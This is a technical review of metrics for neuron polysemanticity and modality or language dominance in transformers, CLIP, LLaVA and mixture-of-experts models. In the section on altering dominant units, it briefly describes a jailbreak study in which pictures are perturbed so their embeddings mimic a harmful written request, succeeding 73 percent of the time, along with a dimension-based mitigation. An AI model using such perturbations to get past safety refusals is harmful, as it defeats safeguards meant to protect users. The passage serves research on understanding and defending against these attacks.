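That third cell responds to a combination, so a single phrase such as "this picture under this rule" describes it. The cat-and-car unit responds to either a cat or a car alone, so a later layer that reads only this unit cannot distinguish the two. A transformer neuron that is active on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers would, like the third cell, have mixed selectivity, in this case for word and topic, but it would be monosemantic.

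### Clustering a neuron's strongest examples

Most metrics start from the inputs that activate a neuron strongly and test whether they form one group or several. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, did this for the feed-forward neurons of the smallest GPT-2. Foote multiplied each number in the vector $x$ entering the neuron by the matching input weight, without adding up the products, and compared the results for two inputs:

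$$e = x \odot w, \qquad d(e, e') = 1 - \frac{e \cdot e'}{|e|\,|e'|} .$$

The entries of $e$ sum to $w \cdot x$, the input to the nonlinearity, so $e$ shows which coordinates produced the activation. An algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest examples or groups until the remaining groups are more than 0.5 apart. The number of groups and the mean distance between examples are both rough measures of polysemanticity.

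Foote collected up to 100 examples per neuron, each of which activated the neuron to at least 75 percent of its highest known activation. The examples for one neuron in layer 7 formed six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. In another neuron, the examples of one behaviour outnumbered those of a second by almost 50 to 1. A researcher who read 20 of these examples at random would miss the rare behaviour about two times in three, and would then probably call the neuron monosemantic.

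The number of groups depends on the 0.5 threshold. Suppose neuron B's examples come from Python, C, algebra and calculus, with a distance of 0.2 between the two programming languages, 0.2 between the two branches of maths, and 0.6 between code and maths. The threshold of 0.5 gives two groups, but 0.7 would give one and 0.1 would give four. The algorithm also produces the full hierarchy, which shows the groups at every threshold but doesn't give a single score.

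The distance itself has a less obvious problem. Foote uses the model's own vectors to avoid imposing structure from outside, but multiplying coordinate by coordinate gives meaning to the coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. Suppose a neuron has input weights (1, 1) and receives two inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both give $w \cdot x = 2$, and the products are (2, 0) and (0, 2), at a distance of 1. If we rotate everything clockwise by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0) and the inputs become (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). Both inputs still give $w \cdot x = 2$, but both products are now (2, 0), so the distance is 0. The method does produce tighter and better-separated clusters than comparing the vectors $x$ directly, though tight clusters are not necessarily meaningful.

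*NeuronScope* (2026) uses a text encoder instead of the neuron's weights. It splits the texts that activate a neuron into short segments with a single meaning each, then clusters the segments. The segments for one neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B formed several well-separated clusters.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to rule out clusters that arise by chance. They tested their index on the channels of ResNet-50, a convolutional image network and not a transformer. For each channel they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted each patch to a vector with CLIP, and sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. They then computed three numbers:

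- $S$, the separation of the clusters. If $a$ is a patch's mean distance to its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the nearest other one, the patch scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and $S$ is the average. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.75.
- $Q$, the match between the clusters and the class labels of the images, measured by mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $D$, how clearly each cluster has a name. CLIP compares the cluster's average with 1,602 short texts, and $D$ is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over clusters.

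Each number then goes through a comparison with 20 randomized versions of the data, which turns it into a value near 0.5 if it is no better than chance and near 1 if it is far better. The index is the product of the three:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D} .$$

The index multiplies three factors, so a channel at chance level on all three scores 0.125, and one weak factor keeps the index low. A channel that responded consistently to dog faces scored lower than one whose patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage.

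The randomization for $S$ does not seem to work as described. Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters should therefore be equally separated before and after, so the comparison cannot test whether they are real. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that $\hat{S}$ alone perfectly separated real channels in the last block from randomized ones, which rotation could not have achieved.

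The rankings are also unstable. Ranking channels by 10 patches correlated at only about 0.21 with ranking them by 50. With 40 patches the correlation was still only 0.42, although all 40 are among the 50. When Gupta and Kumar changed the text encoder, the old and new values of $D$ for 200 channels correlated at about 0.21. Correlations this low might be good enough for comparing whole layers, but not for deciding which of two neurons is more polysemantic. Even comparing layers is uncertain, because channels in the last block scored higher than those in the block before it, but their patches also cover more of the image and so show whole objects, which match class labels and names more easily.

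Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that activated the channel most in an image. A replacement from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as confirmation of the clusters, but the result is odd for a polysemantic channel, since patches from both clusters were among the 50 that activated it most.

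### Similarity weighted by activation

Researchers designed several metrics to test *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of its own units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Bricken and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. These features are not neurons of the original model, so a feature's score does not apply to a neuron, or vice versa.

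The MonoSemanticity score of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts every image in proportion to its activation instead of choosing a fixed number of top images. A separate image model, DINOv2, supplies a similarity $s_{nm}$ for each pair of images. With the unit's activations rescaled to values $a_n$ between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m} .$$

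For example, two pictures of koalas with activations of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 give a score of 0.9. Adding a hockey picture with an activation of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to each koala lowers it to 0.5. (The formula as printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A unit active on one image in a hundred could then score at most about 0.0001, so the reported scores of 0.9 and above for sparse features imply the weighted average.)

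The researchers applied the score to CLIP's vision transformer. The original model's "neurons" were coordinates of its residual stream, not feed-forward neurons, and the best one scored 0.01. In autoencoders with the same number of units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on layer and autoencoder type. Much of this gap may reflect how often the units are active. If a coordinate's activations follow a bell curve, rescaling gives the average image a value near 0.5, so nearly every image counts toward the score. The score is then close to the average similarity among all images, even if the 20 images that activate the coordinate most strongly all show koalas.

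People mostly agreed with the score. The researchers showed 71 people pairs of image sets, each containing the 16 images that most activated one unit, and asked in which set the images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79 percent of 1,000 questions. Agreement ranged from 56 percent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other to 94 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. However, the question was about visual similarity, which can miss an abstract concept. Gupta and Kumar mention neurons in CLIP that respond to a photograph of a famous person, a drawing of the same person and an image of the written name. Such a neuron is monosemantic in the ordinary sense, but its images look very different.

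### Separable activation distributions

A neuron might respond to several concepts at a different strength for each. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic, because its activation reveals which concept is present. They record the distribution of activations $f_i$ for each of $k$ concepts and compare the entropy of the pooled distribution $M$ with the average entropy of the separate ones:

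$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}} .$$

This is the Jensen-Shannon distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. When the concepts are equally common, the numerator is the mutual information between the concept and the activation, so we can reuse the values from the earlier table. C scores 0, B scores $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, and D scores $\sqrt{1.5/2} \approx 0.87$. A would score 0.64, but Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations come from a single concept.

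So D counts as more monosemantic than B, although D responds to all four domains and B to only two. A neuron with an activation of 1 on dogs, 2 on tax law, 3 on rain and 4 on football would score a perfect 1. The metric measures how well an observer could identify the concept from the activation, which is useful but isn't what "monosemantic" usually means. It also needs a list of concepts in advance, so it has the same difficulty with neuron B as any category table.

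Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's hidden state. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, these coordinates had average scores of 0.31 to 0.41 on five labelled text collections, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 for the features of a large sparse autoencoder. The special rule may account for part of the difference, since a feature that is active on only a few tokens scores 1 if they happen to fall in a single category.

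Separability helps with removing a concept from a model. Fereidouni and colleagues weakened only the activation values typical of the concept, and this was more precise on autoencoder features than on the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they instead set whole units to zero, autoencoder features did better in only 19 of 40.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) compares written descriptions instead of examples. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's mean activations, embeds them with a sentence encoder and sorts them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster have in common. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so a low score means high polysemanticity.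 A neuron with one meaning still gets five clusters, but their descriptions should be nearly the same.

Earlier work had labelled a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM produced multiple descriptions for it, including one of quantities and time periods and another of indefinite articles. These may be more closely related than they seem, since they occur together in phrases like "a dozen" and "a year".

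To check a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and measured how often these activated the neuron more than random texts did, where 0.5 is chance. PRISM's best of five descriptions per neuron averaged 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. An older method with one description per neuron reached 0.64 on GPT-2 XL, and another reached 0.55 on Llama. But picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage, and the average over all five was only 0.65 for GPT-2 XL and 0.52 for Llama. The typical description in Llama therefore hardly predicted the neuron's activation, and a polysemanticity score based on such descriptions may partly measure variety in Gemini's guesses rather than in what activates the neuron.

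| Method | Model tested | Units scored |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron embeddings (Foote) | GPT-2 small | Feed-forward neurons |
| Polysemanticity Index (Gupta and Kumar) | ResNet-50 (not a transformer) | Channels |
| MonoSemanticity score (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*) | CLIP and SigLIP vision transformers | Residual-stream coordinates and autoencoder features |
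| Jensen-Shannon separability (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 | Hidden-state coordinates and autoencoder features |
| PRISM (Kopf and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B; GPT-2 small and Gemma | Feed-forward neurons in the first two, autoencoder features in the others |

### The judge and the level of detail

All of these methods except Foote's and the separability score use a second model to measure similarity, so their results can change with the choice of model. In Gupta and Kumar's test, the results from two text encoders barely agreed. Kopf and colleagues found more consistent results when they replaced Gemini with other language models. One open model wrote descriptions of about the same quality, and changing the model that wrote the test texts lowered the scores slightly but didn't change the order of the methods. This shows that PRISM's advantage over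 other methods is stable, but not that two different models would identify the same neurons as polysemantic.

How finely to divide a neuron's responses is a separate choice that better judges would not settle. Kopf and colleagues found that using more clusters improved the best description but made the average one worse, because it split coherent patterns into pieces. *SPICE*, a method for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, chooses the number of clusters for each neuron automatically. This makes scores comparable across neurons, but the rule still depends on a decision about how different two things must be to count as separate, such as whether dogs are one feature or 120 breeds. A polysemanticity score therefore seems much more useful for comparing neurons under one fixed procedure than for counting how many meanings a neuron has.

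### When the shared thing is a word

Clustering by meaning can also separate inputs that have something obvious in common. A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers will seem to respond to two unrelated topics, when it may just be responding to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from this.

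They selected 407 English nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then formed pairs of sentences in which the target words had the same form or not, and the same meaning or not, and recorded the activations of all feed-forward neurons at the target word. Let $O$ be the average overlap between the two sets of activations, measured by cosine similarity. The contribution of word form is

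$$R_{lex} = \frac{O_{\text{same word, different sense}} - O_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{O_{\text{same word, same sense}} - O_{\text{different word, different sense}}} .$$

If the four overlaps were 0.6 for the same word in the same sense, 0.4 for the same word in a different sense, 0.2 for synonyms and 0.1 for unrelated words, $R_{lex}$ would be (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4. Any positive value means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found positive values in every layer of the models they tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, $R_{lex}$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

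This is partly unavoidable, because the residual stream at a word starts out as a fixed vector for that token, so the early layers receive similar inputs whenever the word is the same. For GPT-2, the same measure computed on those starting vectors was already 0.71, which Ait Hou and Hwa use as a baseline. The first layer barely exceeds it, and later layers are well below it. The model seems to start with word identity and gradually add the sense. GPT-2 also reads from left to right, so in "the bank of the river", its neurons' responses to "bank" cannot reflect the sense that "river" indicates. BERT, which reads in both directions, showed a steeper fall in $R_{lex}$.

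Ait Hou and Hwa defined a sense selectivity index for individual neurons, the difference between a neuron's mean activations on a word's two senses divided by its standard deviation within those senses. They called a neuron sense-selective if its index was above 2, and sense-blind if its index was below 0.5 and it was reasonably active. Without using the sense labels, they also looked for form detectors, neurons that are consistently active on one word and much less active on others. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective.

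They then trained simple classifiers to identify the sense from the activations of different groups of neurons. Accuracy was 91.1 percent with sense-selective neurons, 68.9 percent with random neurons, and 41.9 percent with sense-blind neurons, which is no better than guessing between two senses. With each group, accuracy at identifying the word itself was about 85 percent. The results for sense-selective and sense-blind neurons are partly due to selection, because the researchers had sorted the neurons by whether their activations differed between the senses. With only about ten sentences per sense, some neurons would also pass the threshold by chance, so 91.1 percent is too high if the classifiers used the same sentences. The figure for random neurons avoids this problem and suggests that information about the sense is spread fairly widely across neurons.

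The ablations are better evidence. For 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons with their averages at the target word and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Specificity is the difference between the changes for each word's two senses.

| Neurons ablated in GPT-2 | Specificity | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
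| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Chosen at random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

The two selective groups have an average specificity of 1.59, 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group. Most of this difference comes from sense B. For sense A alone, the ratio is under 3, and the sense-blind neurons are about as unspecific as random ones. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the same number of sense-blind or random neurons, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters.

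How much this distorts polysemanticity scores depends on whether one counts input pairs or neurons. About 57 percent of the input pairs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word, but the test set consisted entirely of words with two senses. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score for word identity, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2 changed category. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest form detectors of each word.

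Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the features active on the test words did not distinguish their senses, and an autoencoder four times as large did no better. Ait Hou and Hwa describe one such feature that is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs and responds equally to both senses of 232 words. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature that responds the same way to "church", "kick" and "cell" is unlikely to be identifying a word. "Sense-blind" evidently includes units whose response does not depend on the word at all, which is why the separate search for form detectors matters.

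A neuron that responds to the word "bank" is monosemantic if features can be words, but polysemantic if they have to be concepts. Under either definition, the neuron is poor evidence that the model is packing unrelated concepts into one neuron for lack of space, though researchers often draw that conclusion from a high polysemanticity score.

### Are the groupings arbitrary at all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, argues that the field misread its classic examples of polysemanticity. Cammarata argues that most of them are cases of what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron groups related things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he concludes that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He presents the essay as a working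 hypothesis.

Almost any two sets of images have something in common if the description is loose enough, so a shared shape is easy to find after the fact. The explanation becomes convincing if it predicts new responses, for example that the unit also activates on an open book at the right angle, and less on a cat with its ears hidden. Even then, later layers would need other units to tell cats from cars.

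Cammarata's result on the last layer of the same network, InceptionV1, is harder to dismiss. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons there. He reports that after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated features, the new one should have mixed them too. However, "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and an image classifier needs far fewer concepts than a language model.

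The evidence for transformers comes from a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They cluster the small circuits in which a neuron takes part, rather than clustering texts by meaning, and call each cluster a mode. Most neurons have one mode. This method changes the meaning of "polysemantic" and removes much of the dependence on an outside judge, because it tests whether the model processes two inputs in the same way rather than whether the inputs are related.

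inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives Cammarata's overall figure as about 90 percent of neuron "poles" with one main job, where each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. Counting poles suits gated neurons, but a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative then counts as two clean poles, and by the usual definition it is polysemantic. "Main" job also leaves room for others. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Like Foote's 50-to-1 neuron, it would look monosemantic in a small sample, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the Goodfire work on related grounds, arguing that how interpretable a model appears depends on the texts researchers use.

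Other researchers were more sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with the claim about neurons, since one could describe every neuron correctly and still not know how they work together.

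There is independent evidence that the groupings are not random. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for pairs of features that interfere with each other in two small language models but seem unrelated to a person. Interventions based on the pairs that both models shared changed the behaviour of much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in the predicted way. If each network mixed features arbitrarily, the patterns should not have carried over. But Gong et al. also found that these patterns match human intuition only weakly. The features a neuron combines may well be related for the model, for reasons that no person would think of when looking at the examples.

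## Dominance as a preference for one of two sources

Researchers call a neuron "dominant" in two senses. It may respond more to one of two sources, such as images over text, or it may account for a large share of a layer's output or of the model's behaviour. Neither implies the other. A neuron that is active only on images may add almost nothing to the residual stream, and a neuron with a very large output may respond equally to images and text. This section covers the first sense, which neuroscientists originally measured as a neuron's preference for input from one eye over the other. The next section covers the second.

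### Ocular dominance

Many cells in the visual cortex receive signals from both eyes but respond more strongly to one. In the early 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel sorted cells in the cat's cortex into seven groups. Cells in group 1 responded only to the contralateral eye, which is on the opposite side of the head from the cell. Cells in group 7 responded only to the ipsilateral eye, on the same side, and cells in group 4 responded equally to both. Later studies often compute an *ocular dominance index* instead:

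$$\text{ODI} = \frac{R_{contra} - R_{ipsi}}{R_{contra} + R_{ipsi}} .$$

This is the contrast index that Tripp used for frontal and profile views of heads, applied to eyes. *Callosal Influence on Visual Receptive Fields* calculates it from firing rates and then sorts the cells into five classes, a simplified version of Hubel and Wiesel's scale. If class $k$ contains $N_k$ of the $N$ cells, the bias of the whole sample is

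$$\text{CBI} = \frac{(N_1 - N_5) + \frac{1}{2}(N_2 - N_4) + N}{2N} ,$$

where 0.5 means that the eyes are balanced. With 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 cells in the five classes, the result is 0.6, a slight bias toward the contralateral eye.

The scale is best known from experiments on deprivation. When Hubel and Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed during its first months, most cells came to respond only to the other eye. The index measures the size of such a shift but can't show whether the response to one eye grew or the response to the other shrank. Reporting the two responses separately does show this. *Experience dependent plasticity of higher visual cortical areas in the mouse* reports them separately and finds that responses to the contralateral eye fell after deprivation in three visual areas, significantly in two of them. In adult humans, short-term deprivation shifts the preference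 toward the deprived eye, according to *Response to short-term deprivation of the human adult visual cortex*. Its index is a plain difference between the responses to the two eyes, computed from brain scans for small patches of cortex rather than for single cells, so its values are not comparable with the ODI.

A cell's preference also does not show which inputs reach it. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* describes experiments that used a drug to block inhibition in the primary visual cortex. The preference changed in about half of the cells. Some cells that had responded to only one eye began to respond about equally to both, and some that had responded to both reversed their preference. A cell with an index of 1 may therefore receive signals from both eyes, with inhibition cancelling those from one eye.

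### The index on the example neurons

The same formula works for any two sources that produce non-negative activations. The table applies it to pairs of domains for the four example neurons.

| Neuron | Code against prose | Code against maths | Prose against dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| B | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 |

A and B tie on code against prose, even though B responds just as strongly to maths as to code, because the formula includes only the two sources being compared. The score also doesn't reflect the overall size of the responses. A neuron with an activation of 0.002 on code and 0.0001 on prose scores 0.90, well above D, although it barely responds to either. It therefore makes sense to report the sum of the two responses along with the index, or to leave out neurons whose sum is very small.

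Ocular dominance experiments can show the same picture to each eye, so any difference in response must come from the eye. Code and prose differ in content, so D might indicate a preference for code only because the neuron responds to brackets, which are more common in code. Images paired with their captions, or texts paired with translations, are closer to the ocular design because the content of each pair is similar.

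### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, used such pairs to study CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text. For dimension $d$ of the encoders' final vectors and $M$ pairs, the *Modality Dominance Score* is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|z_{img,i}^{(d)}|}{|z_{img,i}^{(d)}| + |z_{txt,i}^{(d)}|} .$$

For a single pair, this is the ocular dominance index of the absolute values, rescaled to run from 0 (text only) to 1 (image only). Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a dimension at +3 for an image and −3 for its caption gets a balanced 0.5, even though the opposite signs lower CLIP's similarity score for the pair.

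Because the formula averages ratios, every pair has equal weight, however small its values. If a dimension has values of 10 and 10 on one pair and 0.1 and 0 on another, it scores 0.75. Dividing the average image value by the sum of the two averages would give 0.50.

Yan and colleagues call a dimension image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all dimensions, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal if it is in between. These thresholds are relative to the mean, so if the mean were 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.05, a dimension at 0.54 would count as text-dominant even though it responds slightly more to images. This matters because CLIP's scores lean toward images. Scores were more balanced in DeCLIP, which also trains on pairs of images and pairs of texts, and most balanced in a sparse autoencoder trained on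 CLIP's vectors.

Yan and colleagues count 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and 44 cross-modal dimensions in one CLIP model with 1,024 dimensions, yet they describe the cross-modal ones as the majority. If the distribution were bell-shaped, about 700 dimensions would fall within one standard deviation of the mean. For only 44 to fall within that range, nearly all the others would have to sit in two tight clusters just outside it. The counts probably come from different thresholds.

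The units here are coordinates of CLIP's final image and text vectors, not feed-forward neurons. Like the residual stream, these vectors have no privileged basis. Applying the same rotation to both would change the dominance scores without affecting how CLIP matches images with captions.

### Preference created by a threshold

Sparse autoencoders give CLIP's vectors a less arbitrary set of units. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on four vision-language models and scored each feature by dividing its mean activation on images by the sum of its mean activations on images and text. Almost all of the activation belonged to features with scores near 0 or 1. The researchers then tested whether each feature's direction could separate image vectors from text vectors, and many directions did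 hardly better than chance.

Their explanation is that the autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each input. Suppose the cutoff is 5, and a feature reaches 5.1 on images and 4.9 on the matching captions. It will be active only on images and score 1, although it responds almost equally to both before the cutoff. The same can happen in a feed-forward neuron with ReLU. If its input to the ReLU is 0.1 on images and −0.1 on text, its activation is 0.1 on images and 0 on text, and the index is 1. Comparing the values before the ReLU would show whether a strong preference comes from such a small difference.

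### Language specificity of experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces a feed-forward block with many separate ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, studied how two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, process Hebrew and English versions of the same texts. Their *Language Specificity Index* for expert $i$ is

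$$\text{LSI}_i = \frac{a_i^{he} - a_i^{en}}{a_i^{he} + a_i^{en}} ,$$

where $a_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to the expert. They classify an expert as Hebrew-specialized above 0.1, English-specialized below −0.1, and shared in between. An index of 0.1 means that the probability is 22 percent higher for Hebrew, so "specialized" covers rather weak preferences.

| Model | Hebrew-specialized | English-specialized | Shared |
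|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after more training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after more training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

The additional training text was about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English. Both models ended up with more shared experts, and in Nemotron the preferences almost disappeared.

The index describes only how the router uses a whole expert, which contains many neurons. An expert that receives mostly Hebrew tokens might perform the same computation on the English tokens it receives. The counts also combine experts from different layers. Each of Qwen3's 48 layers has its own 128 experts, and Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the index over all layers for each expert number, even though experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. If expert 5 scored 0.8 in one layer and −0.8 in another, their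 average would be 0 and they would count as one shared expert. Since more than half of the original Qwen3's averages still passed the threshold, some individual experts probably have much stronger preferences than the averages suggest.

### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) scored feed-forward neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a language model that receives image patches as additional tokens. They recorded the output of the nonlinearity for all 352,256 neurons in its 32 feed-forward blocks on 23,000 images with descriptions. In LLaVA's gated blocks, this output is only one of the two factors in a neuron's activation. They then set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest so that each neuron's maximum was 10.

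The method counts tokens instead of computing a ratio. For each neuron, it takes the 50 image-text pairs with the highest responses. A pair counts as visually activated if the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and as text-activated if it exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. The neuron's probability of being visual is the share of its 50 pairs that are only visually activated, and its probability of being a text neuron is the share that are only text-activated. Pairs with both kinds of activation count toward "multimodal", and pairs with neither count toward "unknown".

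About 31 percent of neurons had a probability above 80 percent of belonging to one class: 5.4 percent were visual, 14.2 percent text, 5.5 percent multimodal and 5.7 percent unknown. The other 69 percent had no clear class. The clearest visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal ones in the later layers.

Xu and colleagues describe unknown neurons as having low activations on both kinds of token and suggest they may be redundant. However, the thresholds seem to apply to the rescaled values, and each neuron's maximum rescaled value is always 10. If so, a neuron cannot be unknown just because its activations are small. A neuron that detects one word and is highly active once or twice in each description would also be classed as unknown.

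Other researchers use similar names for something that is not a preference. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) defines multimodal neurons by how much they directly raise the score of the next word when a model describes an image. A neuron could qualify whether it raises the score of "dog" only for images or equally in a conversation without images.

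### What happens when researchers alter a dominant unit

If preference indicates function, removing image-dominant units should impair image processing more than removing random units does. Yan and colleagues tested this by setting dimensions of CLIP's vectors to zero and using the modified vectors to classify images and texts.

| Dimensions removed | Image accuracy (%) | Text accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
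| None | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| 426 random | 75.7 | 69.4 |
| 554 text-dominant | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| 554 random | 75.6 | 69.3 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but none is larger than about one percentage point. Removing more than half of the dimensions lowered performance by at most 3 points, so the information must be spread over many of them. Because a separate classifier did the task, the test shows what information remains in the vectors, not how CLIP uses it.

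The result was much clearer in another experiment, in which Yan and colleagues altered a harmless-looking picture so that its CLIP vector resembled that of a written harmful request. When they gave such pictures to LLaVA with the request, the attack succeeded 73 percent of the time. They then adjusted chosen dimensions of the pictures to match a benign picture. The success rate fell to 25 percent when they adjusted text-dominant dimensions, 35 percent with cross-modal ones, 54 percent with random ones and 63 percent with image-dominant ones. In this case, the preference did predict which dimensions carried the meaning of the request. They also copied values from a picture of a horse into an image generator. Text-dominant dimensions tended to transfer the horse, and image-dominant ones its colours and textures, though this is based on looking at a few generated pictures.

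A strong preference can also mark a unit that a task hardly needs. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders with a small penalty that encourages a feature to respond equally to an image and its caption. Most features then responded to both. Removing the features that responded to only one made image and text vectors almost indistinguishable as groups. This had little effect on matching images to captions in five of the six models, but it reduced performance more in the sixth, a version of CLIP. Without the penalty, some single-modality features carried information that images and text share. Whether a feature's preference shows that matching can do without it therefore depends on the autoencoder's training.

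There is less evidence that preference predicts function for feed-forward neurons. Xu and colleagues removed only unknown neurons, so their experiment does not show whether visual neurons are necessary for processing images or text neurons for processing text. Removing unknown neurons amounting to 14.6 percent of all neurons lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images from 65.6 to 58.9 percent, while removing random neurons lowered it to 54.3 percent. Unknown neurons therefore matter less than average, but they are not redundant.

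In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the same fact by naming a person or thing, by showing a picture of it, and by doing both. They used Pan and colleagues' contribution score to find the top neurons in each case. In InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, the top 1,000 neurons for the name and for the picture had an overlap of only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between the picture alone and the picture with the name was about 0.93, so adding the name to a picture evidently made little difference to which neurons ranked highest. An unrelated picture might have the same effect, which would mean that the neurons respond to the presence of an image and not to what it shows.

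This separation affects how well facts can be edited. When Fu and colleagues used existing methods to change a fact through questions with pictures, the models often still gave the old answer to text-only questions. Changing the output vectors of both sets of neurons worked better. This shows that these neurons can store the new fact, but not that they stored the old one.

The evidence on the language specificity of experts is only correlational. Nemotron's average score on Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0 as its experts became shared, and Qwen3's rose from 61.9 to 62.7. But the additional Hebrew text could have caused both the sharing and the higher scores, and Bar Joseph and colleagues did not remove any experts. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers deactivated experts they had classed as multilingual. They could suppress many of these experts in the middle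 layers without a major loss of performance, but doing so in the other layers caused a large drop.

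## Dominance as a large share of a layer's output

A neuron's share of its layer's output depends on the vector $h_i v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream at each token. The simplest contribution metric is the average length of that vector over all tokens:

$$c_i = \overline{|h_i|}\;\|v_i\| .$$

Unlike a raw activation, $c_i$ does not depend on a gated neuron's arbitrary scale or sign. *FFSplit* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a squared version of $c_i$, summed over tokens, which exactly equals the squared error in the block's output from removing only that neuron.

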